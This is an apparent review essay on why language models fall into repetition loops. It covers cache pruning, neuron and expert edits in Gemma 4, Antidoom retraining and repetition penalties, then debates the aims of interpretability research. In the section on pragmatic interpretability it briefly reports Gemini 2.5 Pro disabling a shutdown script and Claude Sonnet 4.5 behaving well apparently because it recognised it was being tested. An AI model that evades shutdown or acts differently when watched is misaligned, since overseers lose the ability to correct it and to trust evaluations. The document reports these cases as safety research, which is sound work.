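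LoopGuard detects loops by monitoring the last 256 tokens, not by measuring attention. It checks for three signs of repetition: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a run of steps where the top token has a probability above 0.9. If it finds at least two and further checks show that the repetition is persistent, it reduces the cache to at most 1,024 tokens. It keeps the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and some of the recent text with the repeated blocks removed. If the loop returns soon afterwards, it keeps less of the recent text.

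The researchers tested two small models with prompts meant to cause loops. They call this set LoopBench, but it is unrelated to the LoopBench in *Circular Reasoning*. One type of prompt asks for a structured list of the people, places and organizations in a long, repetitive news transcript. The other asks the model to interpret a story, correct its interpretation, expand it and repeat the process. The models used greedy decoding and could generate up to 2,500 tokens per output. The table shows the share of outputs that looped, including results for two existing methods for saving memory. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, while StreamingLLM keeps the first tokens and the most recent ones.

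| Cache method | List, Qwen3-1.7B | List, Llama 3.2-1B | Story, Qwen3-1.7B | Story, Llama 3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| StreamingLLM | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| H2O | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| LoopGuard | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Xu, Wu and colleagues suggest that H2O makes loops worse because repeated tokens get high attention scores and so stay in the cache. The results on stories are consistent with this, but StreamingLLM, which doesn't use attention scores, also increased looping on stories, so lost context may be part of the cause.

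LoopGuard's own results are striking, but its measure of success favours it. An output counts as a loop only if it is repetitive and runs to at least 2,480 tokens, and the thresholds for repetitiveness are the same ones that trigger the intervention. LoopGuard's outputs were much shorter, averaging around 1,300 to 1,500 tokens, but the paper doesn't report whether the lists were correct. The story prompts ask the model to keep repeating a procedure, so it isn't clear that stopping is the right response. On a separate test of questions that require facts from several documents, LoopGuard scored 53.61, slightly above the full cache's 50.49, so it didn't seem to harm ordinary use.

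Of the internal signals examined in reasoning loops and long outputs, the cached copies have the strongest evidence of being a cause. Deleting them, along with much of the other context, ended nearly all the loops without changing the weights or the decoding method. This usually took several interventions, an average of 4.8 per output, so whatever started the loop often started it again.

A version that pruned constantly still looped in 79.8% of cases, so the timing or choice of deletions matters. But that version isn't a matched control, which would wait for the same trigger and delete the same number of recent tokens from outside the repetition. The experiment also can't confirm that particular heads lock onto the repeated text, since deleting a token's entries hides it from every head in every layer. The result fits the simpler explanation that a model keeps repeating text because it can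 attend to the earlier copies. It is unknown whether the method would work on long chains of mathematics, where the repeated text may contain results the model still needs.

### When rechecking makes progress

None of these signals cleanly separates useful rechecking from a loop. In the navigation task, every move either brings the walk closer to the goal or returns to a place already visited, but returning isn't a fault in itself. The teacher jumps back 30% of the time and still reaches the goal. The model trained to avoid failed paths also returns to the start after each failure, but then tries something new. Rechecking is circular if the model returns to the same decision and makes the same choice.

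In real chains, researchers can only approximate a measure of progress. Pipis and colleagues came closest by having GPT-5 judge whether a continuation contained a new insight or corrected a mistake, but this requires someone to know what progress looks like on that problem. Duan and colleagues' clusters show whether sentences have returned to similar content, but a chain can also do this while making progress, for example by testing five cases with the same method. LoopGuard uses only wording and probability, and Xu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss repetition in varied words. Such repetition would include many doom loops of the kind seen in the Gemma 4 models.

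Sometimes the difference emerges only later. In the problem about divisibility by 22, Pipis and colleagues had the student continue five times from its first contradiction under greedy decoding. It repeated the mistake two or three more times, then found it and moved on, but got stuck at a later step. A detector that stopped the chain at the third repetition would have prevented the correction. The false alarms in *Circular Reasoning* may include cases like this, since normal chains also contain stretches of doubt that lead to progress.

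### Conversations between models

When two copies of a chat model talk to each other at length without a task, their conversations often drift toward recurring themes that differ from model to model, and some end in word-for-word repetition. This drift usually isn't a loop in the formal sense, because the wording keeps changing. But each reply becomes part of the context for the next, much as earlier attempts do in a chain of reasoning.

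One conjecture is that these conversations are so unlike the training examples that the models revert to patterns learned before their chat training. The evidence is transcripts, which can't identify an internal mechanism. To find one, researchers would have to record activations as the subject narrows and then intervene on them, for example by blocking attention to earlier turns and checking whether the theme still returns.

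## Editing weights to test and remove loops

Most of the interventions so far act only during text generation, and the model returns to normal once they stop. Lazaridis and colleagues instead changed the weights of four Gemma 4 models, so each change applies to every token the model writes from then on. They also tested their edits on new prompts and compared them with random edits of the same size. This makes their study a stricter test than most of whether a loop depends on a few identifiable parts of the model.

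### From a loop to a list of candidates

The four models, from smallest to largest, are E2B, E4B, 26B and 31B. Lazaridis and colleagues asked each model for eight lists: the episodes of the television series *Firefly*, the episodes of *The Wire*, the 88 constellations, the 151 original Pokémon, the Marvel films from 2008 to 2023, the noble gases, the presidents of the United States and the member states of the European Union. They ran each prompt with eight random seeds, both with and without "thinking" (the working a model writes before its answer), and allowed up to 1,536 tokens. Of the 512 outputs, 51 looped, all of them about the constellations, *Firefly* or *The Wire*.

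To find candidate neurons for editing, they recorded one looping output per model and ablated the model layer by layer to see which layers the loop token depended on. They then computed an attribution score Δ (gradient times activation) for each neuron in those layers, which estimates how switching the neuron off would change log P, the log-probability of the loop token.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at one position and 0 everywhere else, and each unit of activation raises the loop token's log-probability by 0.1. The neuron's score is −0.2, so switching it off should multiply the token's probability by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. The researchers then edited the top-ranked neurons and generated complete answers to see whether loops became rarer.

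In each layer of the 26B model, a router selects 8 of 128 experts for every token, and a shared feed-forward network is always active. Removing 100 neurons from the shared network lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, by 34 points. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore looked for experts that the router selected more often inside the loop than before it. The router selected three experts for under 6% of tokens before the loop and over 60% inside it. Like the score for repetition neurons, this comparison measures activity and doesn't show whether the experts cause the loop.

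### Four kinds of edit

The model stores the direction that a neuron adds to the residual stream as a column of weights. All four edits multiply this column by a factor α. This has the same effect on the stream as changing the neuron's activation from a to α·a, so the straight-line estimate of the change in log P is (1 − α) · Δ.

| Edit | Factor α | Estimated change in log P |
|---|---|---|
| Stripping | 0 | Δ |
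| Suppression | between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 | 0.5 · Δ |
| Sign inversion | below 0, such as −0.8 | 1.8 · Δ |
| Amplification | above 1, such as 3 | −2 · Δ |

The first three weaken the loop if the neuron's score is negative, and amplification weakens it if the score is positive. For the 26B model, the equivalent of stripping is masking an expert, which sets the expert's output to zero.

The next table gives the edits that worked best, with the number of loops in 64 outputs before and after.

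| Model | Edit | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | invert one neuron in layer 10, amplify one in layer 12 | 7 → 0 | 6 → 0 |
| E4B | strip three neurons in layer 18 | 8 → 2 | 6 → 0 |
| 26B | mask three of 3,840 experts in layers 21 and 22 | 4 → 1 | 6 → 2 |
| 31B | strip 1,062 neurons in layer 36 | 1 → 1 | 13 → 0 |

None of these edits caused a statistically detectable loss on benchmarks of instruction following, truthfulness, science questions and arithmetic.

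### Why inverting one neuron worked better than removing three

E2B's loops were all soft loops, mostly lists of constellations that ended up repeating a single name. Removing the three neurons in layer 10 that most supported the loop cut the number of loops from 13 to 4 in 128 outputs. Inverting one of them, neuron 3513, eliminated all 13.

In the four loops that survived stripping, the model settled on different constellations with different seeds. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that other neurons in the layer can sustain the same failure after the top three are stripped. Stripping a neuron can only remove its push toward the repeated name, whereas inverting it makes it push against that name, which can offset the push from other neurons.

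Suppose neuron 3513 adds 1.0 to the logit of the repeated name, the next two neurons add 0.3 each and the rest of the layer adds 0.8, for a total of 2.4. Removing all three neurons leaves 0.8. Inverting only the first leaves 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.4. The inverted neuron also lowers the logit more when it is more active. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from which edits worked and did not measure how much the remaining neurons added to the logit.

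Full inversion, with α at −1, also lowered the model's score for following instructions by 2.6 points. Setting α to −0.8 and tripling the strength of a layer 12 neuron that counteracts loops still removed all 13 loops, and the largest loss on any benchmark was 0.74 points.

### Where the loop token is written and where editing works

In E2B's recorded loop, the model gave the start of "Scorpius" a probability of 0.99997. Switching off the MLP in layer 13 lowered this to 0.017, switching off attention in layer 14 lowered it to almost zero, and switching off the MLP in layer 15 lowered it to 0.002. No other layer mattered. Switching off neuron 3513 in layer 10 changed the probability by less than 0.0001, so the neuron would have been easy to miss.

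Lazaridis and colleagues tried edits in every layer from 8 to 20. Removing neurons in a layer that writes the loop token, such as layer 15, was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled on another constellation. Layer 10 was the only layer where editing a few neurons reliably prevented loops without hurting benchmark scores. They suggest that the neuron has a tiny effect at each token, and that these effects add up over hundreds of tokens.

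The neuron's effect may be larger than the change in probability suggests. A probability of 0.99997 means odds of about 33,000 to 1, and lowering it by 0.0001 would reduce the odds to about 7,700 to 1. That corresponds to a change of nearly 1.5 in the difference between logits, enough to turn an even choice between two tokens into 81% against 19%. A neuron can therefore have almost no visible effect inside a loop but a large one earlier, when competing tokens still have similar probabilities.

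Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar gap for facts. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the activations of a few layers at a time. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The layers that bring back most of the probability when restored appear to hold the fact.

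Hase et al. (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then replaced each fact with a false one by editing the MLP weights of a single layer. A stronger tracing effect at a layer did not predict a more successful edit there. In layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

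Part of the reason may be that edits scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

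Hase and colleagues could change a fact by editing almost any layer, while E2B's loops responded to small edits in only one. In both cases, though, finding which layer the output depends on is a different question from finding which layer to edit. Switching off a layer inside a loop shows what the next token depends on at that moment. Whether an edit prevents the loop depends on everything the model writes before the point where the loop would start, so researchers have to generate the whole text to find out.

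### New prompts and random edits

Lazaridis and colleagues had chosen the edits for their results on the eight prompts, so the edits were bound to do well on them. They then kept the edits unchanged and tested them with new seeds on six other prompts. Four of these reworded the requests for *Firefly*, *The Wire*, the constellations and the Pokémon, and two asked for the American states and the chemical elements.

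| Test | Loops before | Loops after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and seeds used to choose the edits | 51 of 512 | 6 of 512 | 88% |
| New prompts and seeds | 46 of 384 | 12 of 384 | 74% |

Most of the effect remained on the new prompts, mainly because of the E4B and 31B models. The single-neuron edit to E2B did much worse than in the original test, where it had removed all 13 loops. On the new prompts, it ended five loops but caused three new ones, reducing the total only from 6 to 4 in 96 outputs. If the edit had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 73% of the time. The edited model also finished fewer answers (81 instead of 90), and its lists contained fewer different items.

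In an earlier version of the paper, Lazaridis and colleagues concluded that changing a single neuron was enough to eliminate E2B's loops and that this showed how localized the failure can be. They also described their grid of prompts and seeds as held-out, although they had used it to choose the edits. In the current version, they correct this, add the tests on new prompts, and state that the edits don't identify a universal loop circuit.

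It also compares each selected edit with five random ones that change the same number of neurons or experts in the same layers and in the same way. The results differ by model:

- **E4B:** The selected edit did better than the random ones, both with and without thinking.
- **31B:** It did better with thinking, where nearly all of this model's original loops had occurred.
- **E2B:** The two-neuron edit did better without thinking. With thinking, the unedited model had no loops at all on the new prompts, so there was nothing for an edit to remove.
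- **26B:** The comparison gave no reason to prefer the three selected experts to random ones.

The 26B model is also the only one whose components the researchers selected by activity instead of estimated effect. That may be why its edit failed this test, but one model isn't enough to confirm this. Random edits are also a fairly weak control for neurons, as they were for repetition neurons, because many random neurons are nearly inactive. E4B provides the best evidence that a few particular neurons matter.

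A small test on another model family was less convincing. In LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, removing 100 selected neurons cut the number of loops on new prompts from 4 to 1 in nine outputs, but one of five random edits did equally well. Removing the selected neurons also lowered the model's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by 6.4 points.

### Different loops point to different neurons

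The search gave different results depending on which loop it started from, although it should find the same neurons each time if a model has one mechanism for looping. Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the search on six loops per model, and the layer with the strongest effect never matched the layer they had originally selected. The rankings of neurons were also almost unrelated, even for loops from the same prompt. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.056 in E4B, 0.122 in 31B, and 0.024 in Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another family.

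These correlations make the disagreement look slightly worse than it is, because most neurons have little to do with any loop and their order is mostly noise. The overlap between the lists of the top 100 neurons is more informative. It averaged 0.097 in E4B and 0.205 in 31B. Both values are low, but well above chance for a layer with thousands of neurons.

The score's formula may contribute to the instability. The derivative of log P with respect to the loop token's logit is 1 − P, which is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and 0.001 when P is 0.999. Positions deep inside a loop, where P is close to 1, therefore add almost nothing to a neuron's score, and the ranking can depend on a few positions where the model was less certain.

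The neurons might also differ because they support a particular repeated answer rather than repetition in general. The 31B model tended to repeat the title "The Message" in loops about *Firefly* and "The Detail" in loops about *The Wire*. Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons separately for each show and tried several ways of combining the rankings. Stripping only neurons near the top of both lists left 9 to 11 loops in 64 outputs, compared with 13 before the edit. Stripping the top 1,000 from the *Firefly* list and the top 100 from the *Wire* list left no loops.

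This limits what the tests on new prompts can show. A reworded question about *Firefly* probably leads the model toward the same title, so an edit that only weakens that title would still pass. Testing whether the edits reduce looping in general would require many prompts, on unrelated subjects, that make the unedited model loop.

### What a repetition penalty does to other tokens

The usual remedy for loops requires no search for neurons. A repetition penalty changes the logit u of every token that has already appeared:

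u′ = u/θ if u is positive, and u′ = u · θ if u is negative,

where θ is the strength of the penalty and 1 means no penalty. Further repetitions of the token don't increase it. Suppose the right next token has appeared before and has a logit of 6, while a wrong one that has not appeared has a logit of 5. With θ at 1.15, the right token falls to 5.2 and stays ahead. With θ at 1.30, it falls to 4.6 and loses.

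This would explain why E4B's Rust programs were sound at a penalty of 1.15 and mostly corrupt at 1.30. Once an invented command such as `writable!` has appeared, the penalty applies to it too, so the model may invent another. Lazaridis and colleagues did not measure the logits, so this is an interpretation. They also saw the damage in refusals, where "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". The E4B model with three stripped neurons needs no penalty, and all 30 of its Rust programs were sound.

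A repetition penalty that is too strong for writing a program can still be too weak to stop a loop. If a loop token has a logit of 20 and the highest-scoring unused token has 12, a penalty of 1.15 only lowers the loop token to 17.4, so the loop continues. Liquid AI calls the repetition penalty a band-aid and prefers to retrain the model.

### Retraining the token that starts a loop

Liquid AI's method, Antidoom, begins by generating answers to prompts that tend to cause loops. In each loop, it finds the first token of the first repeat. In one of the company's models, this token was most often "the" (11.4% of loops), followed by "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But". Each training example consists of the text before this token, the token itself, and up to 20 alternatives that were likely under the model.

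Training makes the alternatives more likely than the loop-starting token at that one position and limits how much the probabilities of other tokens change. Liquid AI also balances the examples so that a few common words don't dominate, because suppressing those words too strongly harms reasoning. The method targets the start of a loop, not the self-reinforcement that sustains it. The company reports that looping in Qwen3.5-4B fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. It adds that further rounds of training may be necessary because new tokens can start loops after the first round.

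Lazaridis and colleagues compared Antidoom with a weight edit that inverted 100 neurons in layer 12 of the same model. They used 140 prompts to choose the edit, then tested both methods on 400 new prompts.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, Antidoom's detector | Loops, Lazaridis detector | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 74 | 88.2% |
| 100 neurons inverted | 104 | 42 | 95.2% |
| Antidoom, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |
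| Antidoom, one full pass through the data | 26 | 23 | 15.4% |

The edit ended 111 of the 181 loops and caused 34 new ones, as measured by Antidoom's detector. Training that stopped early ended all 181 and caused none. Training for too long greatly lowered the model's scores on six of seven benchmarks. Liquid AI warns of this and recommends stopping early.

Training doesn't always work better than editing neurons, however. On Gemma 4 E4B, Antidoom left the number of loops at 18 in 96 outputs, ending four and causing four others. E4B had yielded only 2,080 training examples, compared with 20,000 for Qwen. Editing three neurons had worked well in E4B, so the better method seems to depend on the model and on how many loops are available for training.

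### Outputs that stop looping but never finish

Antidoom ended loops in 181 outputs, but only 68 of them then finished normally. The other 113 ran on to the 4,000-token limit. The weight edit ended loops in 111 outputs, and 57 of them finished. Training with Antidoom therefore ended loops in 70 more outputs than the edit did, but produced only 11 more finished answers from these outputs.

An output that reaches the length limit hasn't necessarily failed. The original model finished only 95 of its 400 outputs, so it finished at most 43% of the 219 that didn't loop. After training, it finished 38% of the outputs that had previously looped, which is not much lower. Some of the unfinished outputs may have been sound reasoning that needed more length, and others may have been repeating the same ideas in different words.

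Many outputs from the larger Gemma models looped. Lazaridis and colleagues ran the 26B and 31B models on the three prompts that had caused loops, with thinking on and limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Each row of the table shows how 48 outputs ended.

| Model | Penalty | Tight loop | Soft loop | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | none | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
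| 26B, edited | none | 6 | 4 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B, original | 1.15 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited | 1.15 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B, original | none | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | none | 10 | 2 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B, original | 1.15 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited | 1.15 | 2 | 5 | 19 | 22 |

Without a penalty, the edits more than halved the number of tight loops but increased endless self-correction by even more, and fewer outputs finished. The edits also made the 31B model worse at completing the list of constellations. At 4,000 tokens, the original model succeeded with five of eight seeds, after checking the alphabet in its working. The edited model usually skipped this check and succeeded with only one seed.

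Suppressing a repeated answer can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. Suppose the model gives a wrong episode title a probability of 0.90, five other wrong titles 0.018 each and the right one 0.01. If an edit removes the first title, the right one rises to 0.10, and the model will still choose a wrong title nine times out of ten. A model that checks its work may reject that title too, try another and continue until it reaches the limit. Reasoning models fall into the same circular reasoning on hard problems. Stopping the loop helps more when the model can already produce the right answer, which is how Liquid AI explains the higher benchmark scores after its training.

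Missing knowledge can't be the whole cause of doom looping, which Lazaridis and colleagues call fundamentally a knowledge problem. The two smaller models presumably store no more information about *The Wire* than the larger ones, yet they finished at least 46 of 48 long outputs in every setting. They may have continued after generating a wrong title, where the larger models kept checking. If so, a doom loop requires both missing knowledge and repeated checks that never end in an admission that the knowledge is missing.

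The repetition penalty helped outputs finish with or without the edit. In the original 26B model, it raised the number of finished outputs from 14 to 29, and editing the model as well added only three more. But a finished list can still be wrong, and in the edited 26B model the penalty more than doubled the number of tight loops.

The researchers also tried to remove doom loops directly by masking additional experts in the 26B model that were active when it wrote phrases such as "Let's try again". The late tight loops disappeared, but the model looped on the Pokémon list, which it had previously completed without looping, and got stuck on "Zapdos" with five of eight seeds. They conclude that these experts also do general reasoning and checking. That may be right, but masking any group of highly active experts might cause new loops, and only a comparison with equally active experts could rule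 this out.

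## The case for studying loops as basic science, and the objections to it

By retraining Qwen3.5-4B, Liquid AI stopped more loops than Lazaridis and colleagues did by editing neurons, and it never had to find out which parts of the model had produced them. Someone who only wants a model that doesn't loop might therefore see little reason to look inside. The case for looking anyway treats loops as an experimental subject, useful for learning how a network's parts produce its behaviour whether or not a remedy follows. It goes roughly like this:

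1. Loops are cheap to produce. Pythia-1.4B fell into one after 82% of ordinary sentence openings under greedy decoding.
2. A program can detect most of them by rule, whereas deception or bad reasoning usually takes a person or another model to judge.
3. They occur in small models with public weights, so anyone can record every activation.
4. Researchers can change one part of the model, run it again and see whether the loop still forms.
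5. The parts involved also do useful work. Induction heads let a model reuse a name or learn from examples, so an account of how they sustain a loop should also say something about copying in general.

The first four steps hold up well, though different detection rules classify borderline cases differently, and loops are less repeatable than they look. Two loops from the largest Gemma 4 model disappeared when Lazaridis and colleagues regenerated them with the software they used for attribution. The fifth step is the least secure, because a model deep inside a loop gives its next token a probability close to 1, and a part of the model may behave differently there than in ordinary text.

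### Networks as objects of natural science

The wider argument for studying neural networks as basic science is older than most of this research. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image-recognition network and complained that their field had no shared way to evaluate results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making claims that an experiment could refute.

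They made this manageable by studying circuits, small groups of neurons together with the weights that connect them. In one circuit, a neuron that detects curves takes its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and the positive weights between them lie along the shape of the curve. They argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. However, each claim covers only a tiny part of what the network does.

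Claims about loops can meet this standard. The claim that inverting a particular neuron prevents loops can be proved wrong, and for the smallest Gemma 4 model it largely failed when Lazaridis and colleagues tried new prompts. They then withdrew their stronger conclusion.

*Zoom In* also conjectures that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a property it calls universality. If so, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If not, they would have to concentrate on a few especially important models and hope that those stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for the conjecture. The evidence from loops is mixed. Induction heads appear in many transformers, but the neurons that matter most can differ between two loops in the same model.

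Defenders of basic science often argue from history. Olah and colleagues point out that the microscope languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings made it a scientific instrument. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, uses the example of the telescope. Galileo impressed the Venetian Senate by spotting distant ships, then turned his telescope to the sky, where there was no practical reason to look. Bau sees a similar opportunity in AI, because researchers can now take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is, but he thinks the field's most important task is helping people understand more themselves.

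Such stories prove little, because people rarely tell the ones about curiosity that led nowhere. A reader also objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, since he was already deeply involved in the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised his text. By the same reasoning, cataloguing the neurons behind a repeated constellation would be idle unless it helped to answer a larger question, such as what determines whether a network copies earlier text or writes something new.

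### What is the understanding for?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, states the main objection. The team once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but progress disappointed them. They now choose problems that matter for whether advanced AI turns out well, and check their progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal.

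Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognized the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the test useful again without fully explaining how the model recognizes tests. Nanda stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that this simple steering also worked better than more complex methods.

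The DeepMind team compare this with their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For months they measured how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations. The accuracy improved, but they couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. They learned more when they tried to use SAEs for a task, such as building classifiers that would still work on unfamiliar data. The SAEs mostly didn't help with that.

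This criticism applies only partly to research on loops. The loop rate is an objective measure, and the team accept understanding as a goal if the researcher uses it to make and test a prediction. They would still ask why the prediction matters. The answer is not obvious for a study of why Gemma 4 gets stuck on *The Wire*. There is a better answer for a study of why a reasoning model keeps making the same mistake, because the team regard reasoning models as a promising and little-explored subject. They describe the problem in a footnote, where they say that too little backtracking leaves one stuck and too much sends one in circles.

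They also recommend trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, they read its reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made the priority clear, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals. Researchers likewise learned much of what they know about loops, including self-reinforcement, by studying outputs. But outputs alone don't show whether a copying head has grown stronger or a suppressing head has weakened. Whether researchers need to know which one happened depends on how they plan to use the answer.

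### If training removes the fault, why explain it?

The DeepMind team credit Stephen Casper, among others, with making similar points earlier. Casper argues as an engineer that people should judge a method by whether it helps them find and repair faults. By that standard, Antidoom did better than the search for neurons in Qwen3.5-4B.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by comparing a fix that nobody understands to changing a program's settings at random until it works again. Such a fix may stop working at any time, and nobody will know why. An explanation would help people predict when the fix will fail, which matters more if future systems differ greatly from today's.

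Antidoom gives this reply some support. It ended Qwen's loops but barely helped Gemma 4 E4B, and slightly too much training ruined Qwen's arithmetic. So far, though, research into models' internals hasn't done better. The weight edits also varied from model to model, and nobody used knowledge of the internals to predict where Antidoom would fail. The reply therefore supports the value of a good account of loops without showing that anyone has one.

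Loops are also a poor example of the danger Gao has in mind. A developer can retrain a model, count its loops the same afternoon and discard the new version if it is bad. Using a fix without understanding it is much more dangerous when the fault is hard to see, as with a model that hides its aims. Loops attract scientists because they are easy to detect, but this also weakens the practical case for explaining them.

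Basic research can also lead to advances in other areas. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts answers the complaint that interpretability has produced no major innovations by pointing to induction heads, whose discovery led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. But one commenter on the DeepMind post hesitated to encourage more curiosity-driven research, arguing that curiosity drove much of the progress that now worries safety researchers.

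The DeepMind team accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and that some of the field should pursue it. But they think too many researchers already do, because it is the work they enjoy most, and suggest checking after about two weeks whether a line of enquiry is making progress. Another commenter replied that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The remaining disagreement is over how much of the field should do undirected research, which no finding about loops could settle.

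The camps overlap. Bau, Casper and Nanda all co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* (2026) proposes a middle course, taken from Donald Stokes's work on innovation, in which researchers start from a practical problem and try to understand it well enough to know where a solution will work and where it won't. This approach suits loops better than either extreme does, because loops are a nuisance to users and the existing remedies fail in ways that nobody can yet predict.

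### Can small models teach anything about large ones?

The Google DeepMind team don't consider GPT-2 Small or similar models a good starting point for exploration, because researchers can too easily end up studying oddities that larger models don't share. They add that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that matters today, which involves large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. These are fairly serious objections to research on loops, since much of the work on individual heads and neurons uses models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

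Gao expects that researchers who fully understood a small model like GPT-1 would know which structures to look for in the larger GPT-2, and could improve their methods accordingly. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of GPT-2 Small with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao says his group can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the group does this by training new models with sparse connections, and Gao is only guessing that the technique will extend to existing models.

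A sceptical commenter doubts that anyone can fully understand language models, because they absorb more of the world's detail than a person could hold in mind. Even an approximate explanation is hard to trust, because other parts of a network may compensate when one is removed, and some heads work against the output. Both problems have already appeared in research on loops, where some loops survived stripping in E2B and some heads seem to oppose a loop.

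### What a claim to have found "the mechanism" must pass

The claim that a certain set of parts is the mechanism of looping is much stronger than the claim that an edit reduces loops. It should come with a prediction that could have failed, ideally one the researchers recorded before the experiment. Vera Zúñiga, for example, stated in advance which result would make him withdraw his claim, although he measured outputs rather than internal parts.

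The parts should also be necessary, meaning that loops end without them, and sufficient, meaning that they can produce a loop. Stimulating a neuron until the model loops shows only a weak form of sufficiency, because the rest of the network is still running and may be mostly responsible for the loop. Showing the strong form requires disabling everything outside the proposed circuit and checking that the model still loops.

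Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the study behind the term "phantom specialization", show how this works for copying. Their prompts contain 21 tokens, all about equally common. Five tokens appear, then a sixth, then ten others, then the first five again, and the model has to supply the sixth. A second version of each prompt replaces the repeated five with random tokens, so that there is nothing to copy. An algorithm goes through the connections between components one at a time, feeding each the signal from the second version, and removes a connection e from the current circuit C if

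KL(p_full ‖ p_C without e) < τ.

Here p_full is the intact model's distribution over the next token, KL measures how far the other distribution departs from it, and τ is a small threshold. The circuit is what remains at the end.

Whether a circuit appears sufficient depends heavily on how strictly researchers isolate it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, circuits scored up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections. A circuit that appears sufficient with extra connections in place may succeed because of them.

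Random controls also guard against false positives. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions, because they deliberately didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI. In one, a simple classifier could predict to some extent whether film reviews were positive from the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network, or on one from partway through training. For loops, researchers could check whether a method finds "loop heads" in an early version of Pythia that hasn't yet learned to copy. If it does, the method is finding something other than the cause of copying.

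Finally, the parts should pass the tests on prompts that weren't used to choose them, be much the same from one loop to the next, and have counterparts in other models. The last condition is necessary only for claims about language models in general.

### Why several circuits can explain the same loop

Even an explanation that passes the causal tests may not be the only one. Suppose a loop token's logit would be 2 below its strongest rival's without any copying, and that attention heads A and B each add 3 to it. With both heads on, the loop token leads by 4. With only one on, it still leads by 1, so either head is enough to continue the loop under greedy decoding. A search that removes parts one at a time and tests A first will drop A and then keep B, because removing both ends the loop. If it tests B first, it will keep A instead. Two researchers could therefore publish different circuits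 for the same loop, and both circuits would pass the researchers' tests.

*Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, in which the data are too limited to choose between explanations. Underspecification mainly affects classifiers and SAEs, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination affects ablation and circuit searches, where researchers need to use more varied interventions. In the example, removing both heads at once would show that each backs up the other.

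In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a very simple function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each could be read as a combination of logic gates in 535.8 different ways on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

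Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of such explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Language models are enormous but also perform many tasks, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations, which raises the totals. But they left many circuits and interpretations out of their search, so the true numbers are higher still.

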